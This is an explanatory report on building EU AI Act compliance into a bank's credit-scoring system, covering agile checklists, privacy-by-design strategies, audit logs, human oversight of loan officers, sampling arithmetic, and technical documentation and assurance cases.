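Eleven people, most of them recruited through the researchers' own professional networks, rated most of the items as sensible. No data scientists or compliance specialists took part, and no lawyer formally checked the items. The researchers collected opinions about the guideline but didn't follow teams as they used it. The bank could still use the 12 items as a reminder of which routines a legal duty can be built into, and base the actual conditions on its own requirements.

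### Level of Done and regulated Scrum

Schrader and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to put the AI Act into an agile checklist, the "Level of Done" that Fabian Hüger and colleagues described in 2023 for machine-learning projects at Cariad, Volkswagen's software company. It adds a layer of criteria derived from the Act to the ordinary Definition of Done. The company can then interpret the Act once for a whole type of project, so each team doesn't have to do it separately and contradictory interpretations are less likely.

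Criteria for machine learning in cars won't suit a loan model. Nobody has validated the approach with practitioners outside Cariad, and the Act was still a draft when the paper came out. The structure is easier to reuse than the criteria. For example, a bank with several credit models could write one shared layer of criteria for all of them and let each team add its own conditions.

An older example from the drug industry better shows how such a process works in daily use. In 2013, Brian Fitzgerald and colleagues published a case study of QUMAS, an Irish company that made compliance software for drug companies and other regulated businesses. QUMAS modified Scrum so that quality assurance staff checked each sprint's work for compliance, and its tools kept requirements, code and tests linked throughout development. The researchers called this continuous compliance, which Usman and colleagues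 contrast with a "big-bang" check just before release.

QUMAS shows that a company can run Scrum under strict rules, which a survey of opinions can't show. But it is one company whose whole business was compliance, so its staff probably needed less persuading than most. Its product also didn't learn from data. Checking code every sprint wouldn't reveal that the bank's loan records had become less representative since the model was last trained.

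### Whether agile work and regulation conflict

The founders of agile development valued working software over comprehensive documentation, while Article 11 requires detailed documentation before release. Two of the practitioners who assessed the 12 items warned that strict rules or documentation duties can slow development. A study of three German organisations by Michael Neumann and colleagues gives this concern some support. It found that staff bypassed company policies to keep up their pace, according to Schrader and colleagues, whose paper Neumann also co-wrote. The policies concerned agile teams' use of generative AI, so the finding applies only indirectly to a team that builds a regulated system, although a data scientist who is late retraining a model is under much the same pressure.

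The AI Act doesn't prescribe an order of work, and the draft of EN 18286 lets the provider define the stages of its own life cycle. The practitioners didn't see the guideline as a threat to agile values. They expected less friction if a team extended its existing meetings to cover compliance than if it held separate compliance meetings, which teams tend to drop first when deadlines approach.

Short development cycles can even help with compliance. Usman and colleagues note that companies often verify compliance late in development, when mistakes are expensive to fix. If the bank's team examines its first batch of loan records in the second sprint, it will learn then that it has no repayment data on refused applicants. A team that waits for the final assessment may already have built the whole model without that data.

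The evidence suggests that agile teams can do what the law requires but will skip duties that take time and don't count towards finishing an item. That is a good reason to put those duties in the Definition of Done, though doing so doesn't remove every conflict. Agile teams like to release small changes often, but the Act requires an assessment before the first release and another after a substantial modification.

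### Who should own compliance

A compliance specialist knows the law and notices when it changes, but usually can't decide what the team does in a sprint. The product owner can, by ordering the backlog, but also has to deliver features and so would be judging their own trade-offs. The whole team makes the decisions that matter, such as which records to exclude, but each member may assume that someone else is checking those decisions.

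Most of the practitioners in the study of the 12 items rejected leaving compliance to the product owner, the Scrum master or a compliance officer alone. Schrader and colleagues recommend writing responsibilities into working agreements and the Definition of Done rather than assigning them to a named role. This protects the team when people leave. However, their interviewees named missing or unspoken ownership as the most common obstacle, and a shared checklist may not fix that. It also wouldn't satisfy the draft of EN 18286, which requires a specific role to be accountable for the approval of risk controls.

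The bank can share the work and still name the people accountable for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a scheme that does this for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The bank doesn't have to follow that code, but the code's four responsibilities fit a loan model well.

| Responsibility | What it involves | At the bank |
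|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the organisation handles risk | Risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks of a particular system | Head of consumer lending, who works through the product owner and the team |
| Support and monitoring | Advising the owner and watching how the risks develop | Compliance lawyer and model-risk specialist |
| Assurance | Checking independently that the arrangements work | Internal audit |

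The code also requires providers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Ericsson's experience suggests these resources matter as much as the division of roles. A central unit at the company writes general requirements for more than 100 products and proposes design rules for meeting them. For each release of the product that Usman and colleagues studied, product management selects the requirements that apply, and system management works out which parts of the product they affect. Development units build those parts, and a verification unit tests them and reports which ones comply.

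Compliance was difficult even though every step had an owner. Participants considered interpreting the requirements the hardest part, and different units sometimes read the same requirement differently. They also lacked dedicated time and people for compliance, and developers and testers coordinated poorly. The study had only eight participants, all dealing with one company's requirements, but the researchers found similar difficulties in earlier studies of other industries.

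### How lawyers and engineers can work together

Usman and colleagues found these problems by running a simple workshop that other companies can copy. Six people, including a product manager, two architects and a product owner, met for three hours. They filled in 11 large sheets, one for each compliance activity they took part in. Each sheet recorded the activity, its difficulties, what the person needed and from whom, and what the person produced and for whom. They then presented the sheets to one another. The researchers interviewed the verification unit separately so that everyone could speak freely.

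At the bank, a data scientist might write that DATA-07 needs an approved list of protected groups from the lawyer. If the lawyer's sheet doesn't include that list as an output, the examination depends on a document that nobody is preparing. Participants in the workshop would discover this in an afternoon. Internal audit could be interviewed separately, because people may hesitate to admit gaps in front of an auditor.

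In everyday work, the lawyer only needs to join backlog refinement when an item raises an open legal question and to hold a regular consultation hour, which one practitioner in the agile study recommended. The lawyer's answer should go into the requirement's interpretation field, where developers will see it. At Ericsson, system management already adds explanations to the general requirements, and participants wanted to extend this into a shared interpretation for their own product.

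Engineers also have to explain the system to the lawyer and to the people who review its output. A loan officer who doesn't understand what the score leaves out can't review it properly, so Schrader and colleagues recommend training people before relying on their oversight.

### A Definition of Done for the credit-scoring team

The bank's team could start with the following conditions. The first three apply to every item and the others only where relevant, so that a small change to on-screen wording doesn't require a bias report.

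| Applies to | The work is done when | AI Act article | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | The item lists the requirements it affects or states that it affects none | 11 | Developer |
| Every item | Someone has compared the change with the list of known risks and updated the list if necessary | 9 | Product owner |
| Every item | The technical documentation describes the system as it now works | 11 | Colleague who didn't make the change |
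| New loan records | The DATA-07 report covers every group on the approved list, and the reviewer has explained each large difference or ordered a correction | 10 | Reviewer named in DATA-07 |
| New or retrained model | Accuracy and error rates are within the approved limits, and the team has stored the results under the model's version number | 15 | Data scientist who didn't train the model |
| Change to the scoring software | A test application produces a log entry with the time, model version and score | 12 | Tester |
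| Change to what officers see | A loan officer has used the new screen, understood the score and set it aside, and the instructions match the screen | 13, 14 | Loan officer |
| Open legal question | The lawyer's answer and reasons are in the requirement's interpretation field | 17 | Lawyer |

Release approval and the conformity assessment are missing because they concern the whole system, so repeating them for every item would be pointless. Monitoring after release needs its own backlog items. Schrader and colleagues advise less experienced organisations to start with roles, risk and quality and add monitoring later, since adopting everything at once can overwhelm a team. The bank can follow that order while building the system, as long as it finishes the monitoring plan before release.

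The checklist will fail if people tick the boxes without doing the checks. The condition on risks is the most vulnerable, since anyone can glance at the risk list and declare that nothing has changed. The team could look for this in its retrospectives. If the risk list hasn't changed in six sprints of work on a new model, someone should pick a few finished items and ask what the product owner compared them with.

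## Designing the system to meet the rules

A team can pass every check in its Definition of Done and still have a design that makes compliance hard. If the bank keeps loan records, marketing profiles and data on ethnic origin in one database, it can forbid the scoring software to use certain data but will struggle to prove that the software never does. Kosenkov and colleagues describe design for compliance as choosing a structure that makes the system verifiable and adaptable to later changes in the rules. Privacy engineers have been turning legal principles into such structures the longest.

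### Privacy by design and its critics

Ann Cavoukian developed privacy by design in the 1990s as privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada. An international conference of privacy regulators endorsed it in 2010, according to the *Guide to Privacy by Design* from the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority. It has seven principles:

1. Prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them.
2. Make privacy the default setting.
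3. Build privacy into the design.
4. Look for designs that serve privacy and other aims together, without trade-offs.
5. Protect data from collection to deletion.
6. Keep the system's workings visible.
7. Put the user's interests at the centre.

An engineer can agree with all seven principles and still not know what to build. Seda Gürses and colleagues made this complaint in 2011, and Sarah Spiekermann wrote about the difficulty of implementing the principles a year later. Constellation Research's *A critique of Privacy by Design* (2017) also objects that the principles give system designers little tangible guidance. The fourth principle is the hardest to accept, because trade-offs are common. The bank can't test for bias against an ethnic group without some information about ethnic origin, which a privacy engineer would rather not collect.

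Researchers have since added more principles. *A systematic literature review of security and privacy by design principles* (Del-Real, De Busser and van den Berg, 2025) found 38 principles for privacy alone in 82 documents on privacy and security, but only half of them appeared in five or more documents. *The trouble with Article 25 and how to fix it* criticises the abstract wording of the GDPR's article on data protection by design and notes that the article gives few examples beyond pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

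### Hoepman's eight strategies

*Privacy Design Strategies* (Hoepman, 2012) offers the most practical approach, with eight strategies derived from data protection law. The strategies are more specific than principles but don't prescribe a technology, so a team can use them before it knows what the system will look like. A later booklet of the same name (Hoepman, 2022) adds tactics, which are different ways to carry out each strategy.

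| Strategy | Aim | Tactics | In the credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Process as little personal data as possible | Select, exclude, strip, destroy | The application form asks only for data on an approved list |
| Separate | Keep data from different contexts apart | Isolate, distribute | Data on ethnic origin for bias tests sit in a database that the scoring software can't open |
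| Abstract | Process data in as little detail as possible | Summarise, group, perturb | The model receives monthly spending totals instead of single card payments |
| Hide | Protect data or break their link to a person | Restrict, obfuscate, dissociate, mix | Data scientists see codes instead of borrowers' names |
| Inform | Tell people about the processing in good time | Supply, explain, notify | Applicants learn which data affect the score before they apply |
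| Control | Give people adequate control over their data | Consent, choose, update, retract | Applicants can correct a wrong income before the bank scores them |
| Enforce | Adopt a privacy policy and make sure it works | Create, maintain, uphold | The software refuses requests for scores from the marketing department |
| Demonstrate | Show that the processing respects privacy | Record, audit, report | The team records why the model needs each piece of data |

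Hoepman recommends asking all eight questions about everything the system does with data, from collection to deletion, and then repeating them for each of its components. The answers lead to particular technologies. For example, the bank has to erase refused applications after a set period, but copies remain in its backups. It can encrypt each backup with a key for one retention period. When the period ends, the bank destroys the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once. But if the bank loses a key early, it also loses records it still needs.

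Neglecting a strategy can create a lot of work later. Hoepman and some students once used their right under privacy law to ask organisations for the personal data held about them. Some organisations replied with screenshots of their databases. A mobile phone company's help desk rang one student to ask whether he really wanted to go ahead with the request, because answering it would take hours if not days.

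The strategies have no order of priority, and some of them conflict with the AI Act. To minimise data, the bank would delete the details of an application early, but the Act's logging duty favours keeping them. The bank can often resolve such a conflict through separation, by storing the data where only an auditor can reach them. Hoepman supports the strategies with examples but doesn't compare teams that used them with teams that didn't, so their main merit is giving engineers and lawyers the same short list of questions.

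### Making legal roles and data flows visible

To answer those questions, the team has to know where the data go. Lawyers describe this in a privacy assessment and engineers describe it in diagrams, but the two descriptions diverge as the system changes. In *An Architectural View for Data Protection by Design*, Sion, Dewitte and colleagues connect the two with an architectural viewpoint for data protection.

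The engineers' half is a data flow diagram showing outside people and systems, processes, data stores, the flows between them and the trust boundaries. The legal half lists each activity that uses personal data, with its purpose, its legal basis, the kinds of data and people involved, and the role of each organisation. Under the GDPR, that role may be controller, which decides why and how to process data, or processor, which processes data on the controller's behalf. Rules link each listed activity to the processes and data stores that carry it out.

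Suppose a developer at the bank adds a flow from the marketing database to the scoring model. An ordinary diagram would only show another arrow, but in the linked diagrams the flow needs a purpose, and the team can trace the data back to the activity that first collected them. The data were collected for marketing, so someone has to decide whether the law allows the bank to reuse them for credit scoring. The bank would notice the new use before release instead of after a complaint. Another rule requires every input to come from an earlier recorded step, which would expose an undocumented score from a credit agency.

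Sion and colleagues tried the viewpoint on a simplified model of one system, which monitors heart patients at home. The links showed that if the risk calculation no longer needed body temperature, four other parts would have to change: the sensor, the phone app, the patient database and the doctor's screen. Their prototype could check whether a diagram was complete, but the automatic legal checks were unfinished. The viewpoint also cannot represent safeguards such as encryption, and its roles come from the GDPR, so the bank would have to add "provider" and "deployer". Other researchers have continued this work, including Kunz and Xu (2023), who extended data flow diagrams so that architects can compare the privacy of alternative designs.

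### Architectural patterns for an AI system

Once the diagrams reveal a problem, the team can look for a pattern that solves it. Lu and colleagues describe several product patterns that fit duties in the AI Act.

The bank retrains its model and updates the surrounding software on different schedules, so it can easily lose track of which versions ran together. A co-versioning registry stores the data, code and settings behind each model, along with the software version that used it, so the bank can trace any score to the exact model and training records. Developers have to record all this for every change, which raises development costs. An entry is also of little use if the bank has since deleted the training data, so the team should store the bias report with the entry.

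**AI mode switcher.** Article 14 requires a way to stop the system. This pattern provides one by turning off the AI component while the rest of the system keeps running. A built-in guard can also limit the component to conditions it can handle. The bank's guard could withhold the score for applicants with no local credit history, because the model was trained on few of them. The switch helps only if officers can still assess a loan without a score. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that specialists who rely on AI may gradually lose the skill to check it, so the bank should have officers decide some applications unaided.

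A **multi-model decision maker** has two or more models assess the same case and accepts the result only if they agree. Otherwise, a person decides. This can catch an error that only one model makes, but it requires building and maintaining several models. It would do little about the bank's main data problem, which is that records of past loans leave out refused applicants. Two models trained on those records could agree on the same mistake.

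A **continuous validator** compares the system's results with its requirements during use and sends an alert when they diverge. The bank has to design it to account for a delay, because most defaults occur months or years after the loan. The validator can compare approval rates between groups every week, but it can't measure accuracy well until borrowers have had time to miss payments.

Lu and colleagues give known uses of their patterns, such as the driver-assistance features that Tesla owners can switch off. These examples show that companies can build the patterns, but not how much harm the patterns prevent.

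### A log that can reconstruct a decision

The "ethical black box", named after an aircraft's flight recorder, is Lu and colleagues' closest pattern to the automatic logging that Article 12 requires. It continuously records the system's inputs, the actions of the system and its operator, and the results. The team still has to decide which data to record and where to keep them.

A good test of the design is whether someone can reconstruct a single decision. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant in June 2028 and she complains in November. A record of only the time, model version and score would show which model was used, but not whether it used the wrong income or whether the officer had already decided to refuse her.

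| The log records | So the bank can find out |
|---|---|
| Application number and time | Which decision the complaint concerns |
| Versions of the model and software | What calculated the score |
| Each input as the model received it | Whether the model used wrong or outdated information |
| Score, explanation and warnings on the screen | What the officer saw |
| The officer's view before seeing the score | Whether the score changed the officer's mind |
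| Final decision, officer and reason | Who decided, and why |
| Later corrections and reviews | Whether anyone found an error |

Copying every input into the log creates a second store of sensitive data. Logging a link to the application record instead avoids this, but if the applicant later corrects her income, the link will lead to a figure the model never used. The team can solve this by keeping dated versions of the record and logging which one the model received.

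Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, suggest checking that an audit log is complete, indexed by article of the AI Act, tamper-evident, kept long enough, consistent in format and easy to export, and that it links all entries about the same request. To make the log tamper-evident, the software can store in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, it will no longer match the code stored in the next one.

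The team can test the log before release by picking logged test applications at random, loading the recorded model version and recalculating each score. If a new score differs from the logged one, the log lacks something that affected the result.

### Three modes of human oversight

Article 14 requires more than an override button. The design must also let people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight is an organisational design problem before it is an interface problem. Before designing any screens, the bank has to decide who reviews what, when, and how much time they get.

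Paul and Nandy distinguish three modes of oversight and choose between them by how serious and how reversible an action is.

| Mode | How it works | Possible use at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The system waits for a person | A loan officer decides every application |
| Review soon after | The system acts, and a person checks within a set time | The system asks for a missing payslip, and an officer checks the request the same day |
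| Sampled review | People check a random sample of actions | A senior officer re-examines some finished decisions |

A person needs to approve refusals before they take effect, because an applicant may take a more expensive loan elsewhere before a later review can help. The safety of this mode depends entirely on how well the person checks, even though it looks like the safest of the three. An officer with two minutes per application will approve most of what appears on the screen, so Paul and Nandy also compare the reviewers' capacity with the length of their queue.

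### How many decisions to sample

Sampled review lets the bank check the officers and the model together. Suppose 1% of finished decisions contain a fault, such as a wrong income. A randomly chosen decision is sound with a probability of 0.99, so the probability that *n* decisions are all sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, that probability must be no more than 0.05:

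*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The senior officer therefore has to check 299 decisions. The number is almost the same whether the bank made ten thousand decisions or a million.

The calculation assumes that the bank draws each decision independently and at random from the whole period. If the senior officer takes the first 299 decisions of the month, the sample will miss a fault that began on the 20th. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every fault. A reviewer who notices only half of them will see a fault in 0.5% of decisions, so the sample must double to 598. The table assumes 15 minutes per review.

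| Faulty decisions | Faults the reviewer notices | Decisions to check | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 | 75 hours |
| 1% | Half | 598 | 150 hours |
| 1% | One in five | 1,497 | 374 hours |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 | 749 hours |

If a full-time employee works about 150 hours a month, a monthly sample of 299 applications takes half of one employee's time and a sample of 598 takes all of it. Rechecking all 5,000 monthly applications would take more than eight employees.

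Seeing no fault in 299 decisions is fairly good evidence that the fault rate is below 1% overall, but weak evidence about the rate in small groups. If one applicant in ten is under 25, the sample will include about 30 of them, which gives only a 26% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of their applications. The bank needs 299 decisions from each group it wants to check separately. A larger sample also won't reveal a fault that the reviewer never recognises. The figure of 598 is right only if the reviewer has an even chance of noticing each fault.

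### Whether reviewers catch errors

People may notice fewer than half of an AI system's errors. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of them deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

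The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions to label data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer.

The experiment closest to the bank's case comes from the European Commission's research centre and is described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. It began with 528 people in Italy and Germany. In the lending part, each person received a sum that tripled in value and chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers trained one model to predict repayment from data that included gender and nationality, and a "fair" model that excluded both. A parallel hiring task used an arithmetic test.

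Then 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI advice, some got advice from the fair model and some got it from the discriminatory one. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. They favoured women without advice, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the discriminatory model. The discriminatory model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model didn't remove bias by nationality. Human decision-makers therefore didn't stop the model's bias from reaching applicants, even after an explicit warning.

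Yet even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, these professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The stakes were a few euros and participants got no feedback, so the exact rates may not carry over to real lending. But the bank has to plan for the possibility that its officers will both accept bad scores and override good ones.

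Training may help people reject wrong AI advice but not help them accept correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The rate of following wrong AI advice was 3.9% among the cadets and 9.0% among the public, but the cadets weren't correspondingly more willing to accept correct advice. The cadets also differ from the public in ways other than training.

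There is still a good case for having a human decide. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Gaudeul and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because their participants saw only the information the model had. A loan officer can learn facts the model lacks, such as that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave. The officer adds most when the system is designed to let them take such facts into account.

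### Designing for a fallible reviewer

The bank's screen should ask for the officer's own view before it shows the score. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that requiring people to decide first reduces over-reliance. It also found that explanations can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A line such as "income: €2,100, from the March payslip" is therefore more useful to an officer than a list of the model's numerical weights, because the officer can check the figure against the payslip.

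Having the officer decide before seeing the score takes time, but it also lets the bank measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a way to do this by counting how often a wrong AI output overturns a correct human judgement. The bank can get this count from its log, which contains the officer's view before and after the score. A senior officer needs to judge which view was right, and should read the file before seeing either the score or the first decision.

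Accepting a score and setting it aside should take the same effort. If the screen requires a written reason only from officers who disagree, they will disagree less often. The bank could require a short reason in both cases. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The bank could tell officers to override the score when they know a relevant fact that the model doesn't take into account, and to record that fact. The bank should then compare approval rates between groups twice, once using the scores alone and once using the officers' final decisions. If a gap appears only in the second comparison, retraining the model won't close it.

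Before release, the team should test the officers and the screen together. It can plant errors in some of a set of old or invented applications, so that no real applicant is harmed, and measure the share of errors the officers catch. That share replaces the guess of one half in the sampling calculation. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, argued that nobody should rely on human oversight that fails such a test. If the bank's officers catch only one in five planted income errors, the team needs an automatic check of the income field against the payslip, and it shouldn't list the officers in its risk file as the safeguard against that error.

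## Writing the documentation and the argument for compliance

The results of testing the bank's officers belong in the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. This documentation is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that states authorise to assess certain high-risk systems. No notified body checks a credit-scoring system, so the first outsider to read the bank's documentation will probably be an official of the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is usually the financial supervisor. The people who built the system may have left by then.

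### What the file must contain

Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents under nine points, which the European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out in full.

| Point | Contents | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description: purpose, version, connected software, hardware, user interface, instructions | What version 1.4 does and which systems it reads from |
| 2 | Development: design choices, architecture, data, human oversight, tests, cybersecurity | Where the loan records came from, and the test reports |
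| 3 | Limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harms | Error rates for applicants under 25 |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why the team counts wrongly refused applicants separately from missed defaults |
| 5 | Risk management system | Known risks and the measures against each |
| 6 | Changes over the system's life | Differences between model versions |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | The bank's own solutions for Articles 9 to 15 |
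| 8 | EU declaration of conformity | The bank's signed statement that the system complies |
| 9 | Monitoring after release | The plan for comparing predicted defaults with real ones |

Point 7 currently creates the most work, because the bank has no harmonised standard for Articles 9 to 15 and must describe its own solutions in detail. Point 2 has the strictest rule on evidence, which requires the responsible people to date and sign every test report.

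Small and medium-sized companies may provide the same information in a simplified form. The 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this option to small mid-caps, which are too large to count as medium-sized but still fairly small. Companies that choose this option must use a form designed by the Commission, and notified bodies must accept it. The Commission doesn't appear to have published the form as of early December 2026, so a start-up preparing its file now has to work from the full annex. The bank in the example is too large to use the form.

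A provider must keep the file available to authorities for ten years after release, so the bank must keep it until early 2038. A financial institution keeps the file with the records it already holds under financial services law (Future of Life Institute, *Article 18*).

Some of the evidence will remain after the data behind it are deleted. If the bank uses data on ethnic origin to detect bias, the amended Act requires it to delete those data once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. The bias report therefore has to make sense to a reader who can't rerun the test.

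### Datasheets, cards and templates

Several of the documents that could fill this file are older than the Act. The datasheet designed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues explains why someone created a data set, what it contains, how they collected it and who maintains it. The bank's datasheet would record that its loan data include no repayments by refused applicants. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. In the same year, IBM researchers proposed FactSheets, modelled on suppliers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard. FactSheets cover the model's origin, safety and security as well as what a model card contains.

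None of these covers the whole annex. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of six widely used approaches in which FactSheets covered the most of the Act's requirements, followed by model cards and an OECD classification scheme. Datasheets and similar documents covered data well but little else.

Golpayegani and colleagues designed AI Cards to summarise a whole system in nine sections, including its intended use, components, human involvement, risks and planned changes. Each card has a machine-readable version built on web standards for linked data. A bank with dozens of systems could query these versions to find every system with a discrimination risk but no measure against it.

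The evidence that people can use AI Cards is limited. In a survey, 23 students of law and data protection gave AI Cards a mean usability score of 66.3 out of 100, slightly below the 68 that usability researchers usually treat as average. The students had seen a presentation but hadn't documented a real system. They asked for the system's limitations and test dates, which an authority would also want.

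*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides three templates written for the AI Act, one each for data, models and applications, so that each team can document its own part and refer to the other documents instead of copying from them. Teams keep each finished version unchanged so that they can later reconstruct what they knew at the time. In one example, the completed template for a model that traces people's silhouettes in photos showed that the model performed worse for some body shapes. Developers of a clothing-size application could see from this that they should test for the same weakness.

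The researchers interviewed 15 people, including one from banking and one from finance. Eight worried about duplicating information across the templates, and many found the full set overwhelming for someone responsible for a single task. Some developers saw no reason to record hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns. Lucaj and colleagues argue that lenders need this record, because a team that tunes a loan model only for predictive accuracy may lower approval rates for groups that lenders often refused in the past. The Act doesn't explicitly require hyperparameters, though point 2 does require the documentation to state what the system optimises for. The bank should keep the hyperparameters in its version records and explain in the file why it chose its objective.

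An AI bill of materials adds models and data sets to the usual list of software components. Software can produce much of this list automatically. In the credit-scoring test by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, it identified the machine-learning library and 12 dependencies. When someone finds a security flaw in a library, the bank can use the list to see which versions of its system contain that library.

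The table below compares the documents' stated contents with Annex IV. Each row is a judgement about fit, since a heading on a template doesn't guarantee enough detail beneath it.

| Document | Parts of Annex IV it can fill | What it leaves largely empty |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Data in point 2 | Everything about the model, software and use |
| Model card | Purpose in point 1, test summaries in point 2, performance and limits in point 3 | Architecture, oversight, and points 5 to 9 |
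| FactSheet | The same as a model card, plus some origin and security information in point 2 | Full development records, and most of points 5 to 9 |
| AI Card | Summaries of points 1, 3, 5 and 7, and planned changes in point 2 | Detailed data and model records, test logs, monitoring plan |
| TechOps templates | Most of points 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 | Reasons for choosing the metrics, and the signed declaration |
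| Bill of materials | Software versions in point 1, third-party components in point 2 | Purpose, tests, risks, oversight and monitoring |

The bank could use the TechOps templates as its main structure, attach a generated bill of materials, and write point 4 itself. An AI Card would then be a useful first page for the supervisor.

### The traceability matrix

Even with a complete set of templates, a reader may have to search for the test behind a particular claim. A traceability matrix links each claim to its test, with one row for each requirement. The bank's matrix might contain these rows in September 2027.

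| Provision | Requirement | Design decision | Test | Result and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(f) | DATA-07: examine new loan records for differences between protected groups | Separate database for sensitive data, open only to the comparison script | Script 2.1 compares every approved group | 6 September, data set 2027-08: three large differences, two explained and one corrected; report BR-12, signed by the reviewer |
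| Article 12 | LOG-02: reconstruct any score from the log | Log records the versions of the model, software and application data | Recalculate 50 randomly chosen test scores | 14 September, model 1.4: all 50 match; report LR-04 |
| Article 14 | OVER-03: officers catch at least 80% of planted errors | Screen asks for the officer's view first and shows the source of each input | Officers assess 100 old applications with planted income errors | 20 September, model 1.4, screen 3: 41 caught, so the test failed; report OR-02 |

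A reader can follow a row from the law to the tests, where an empty cell marks a duty that nobody has implemented or tested, or work back from a test to see why it exists. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues extend the chain further up. If women's and men's outcomes differ too much, a reader can trace the failed check to the chosen remedy, the risk of discrimination, the company's objective and finally its policy.

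The matrix takes effort to maintain, so the bank should link to fixed identifiers such as BR-12 rather than to "the latest report". The matrix also can't show whether a test is the right one. For example, all 50 log entries could match even though the log omits something an applicant's complaint depends on.

### Building an assurance case

An assurance case deals with that gap by stating why the evidence supports the claim. It has a claim about a system in a particular setting, an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each. Good cases also list the doubts that could defeat the argument. Companies have long used safety cases, the best-known kind, for hazardous systems such as nuclear plants and military aircraft. Paul and Nandy cite work by Momcilovic and colleagues that uses assurance cases to argue that language models meet robustness requirements.

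The AI Act doesn't require an assurance case, but one would suit point 7 of the annex, where the bank explains its own solutions. Human oversight is a good subject for one because no single measurement can show whether it works.

Suppose the bank claims that its loan officers can effectively oversee the scoring system. The argument is that they can if they understand the score, notice when it is wrong, can set it aside, and have time to do all this.

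| Smaller claim | Evidence in the first draft | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Officers understand the score | 20 officers explained sample scores correctly | Were the samples all easy? |
| Officers notice when a score is wrong | Every officer completed a training course | Does attending a course mean that they notice errors? |
| Officers can set a score aside | Screen test and matching log entries | Do managers discourage it? |
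| Officers have enough time | Staffing plan allows 15 minutes per application | Does the plan hold in busy months? |

The argument itself is open to doubt as well, because Article 14 also requires a way to stop the system and none of the four claims covers that.

The second row is the weakest because a training record shows only that officers attended. The matrix also contains a direct test, in which officers missed 59 of 100 planted errors. Whoever wrote the first draft looked for evidence to support the claim and left out the test result that contradicted it.

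The bank has to change both the system and the claim, because the officers miss income errors and replacing the training record with a better-looking document wouldn't fix that. It adds an automatic check of the stated income against the payslip and stops relying on officers to catch that error. It now claims that officers notice relevant facts the model lacks, such as a recent parental leave. In a test with fresh applications, they catch 88 of 100. The 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 93%, so the result only just supports the bank's minimum of 80%.

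One doubt remains because the officers knew someone was testing them. The bank can reduce this doubt by repeating the test unannounced after release, and should record the doubt in the file until then.

### Whether assurance cases find faults

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so she would rather they look for ways it could be dangerous.

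The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 is the best-known evidence for her view. A fire killed all 14 people on board, although a safety case for the aircraft type had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades, which undermined their work on the safety case.

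Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and renamed "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. A study of British hospitals offers some support for keeping them. Elisa Liberati and colleagues (2024) examined 13 safety cases that clinical teams had written about their own work. Writing them helped the teams find hazards, including some previously hidden ones, but it took scarce skills and time. Staff couldn't fix some of the hazards they found because the causes lay elsewhere in the organisation.

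Neither example compares assurance cases with another method on the same system. Haddon-Cave reviewed a case that had already failed, and the hospital findings rely heavily on interviews with people in the programme. The contrast is still informative because the hospital teams set out to find hazards, while the Nimrod's assessors mostly assumed there were few to find.

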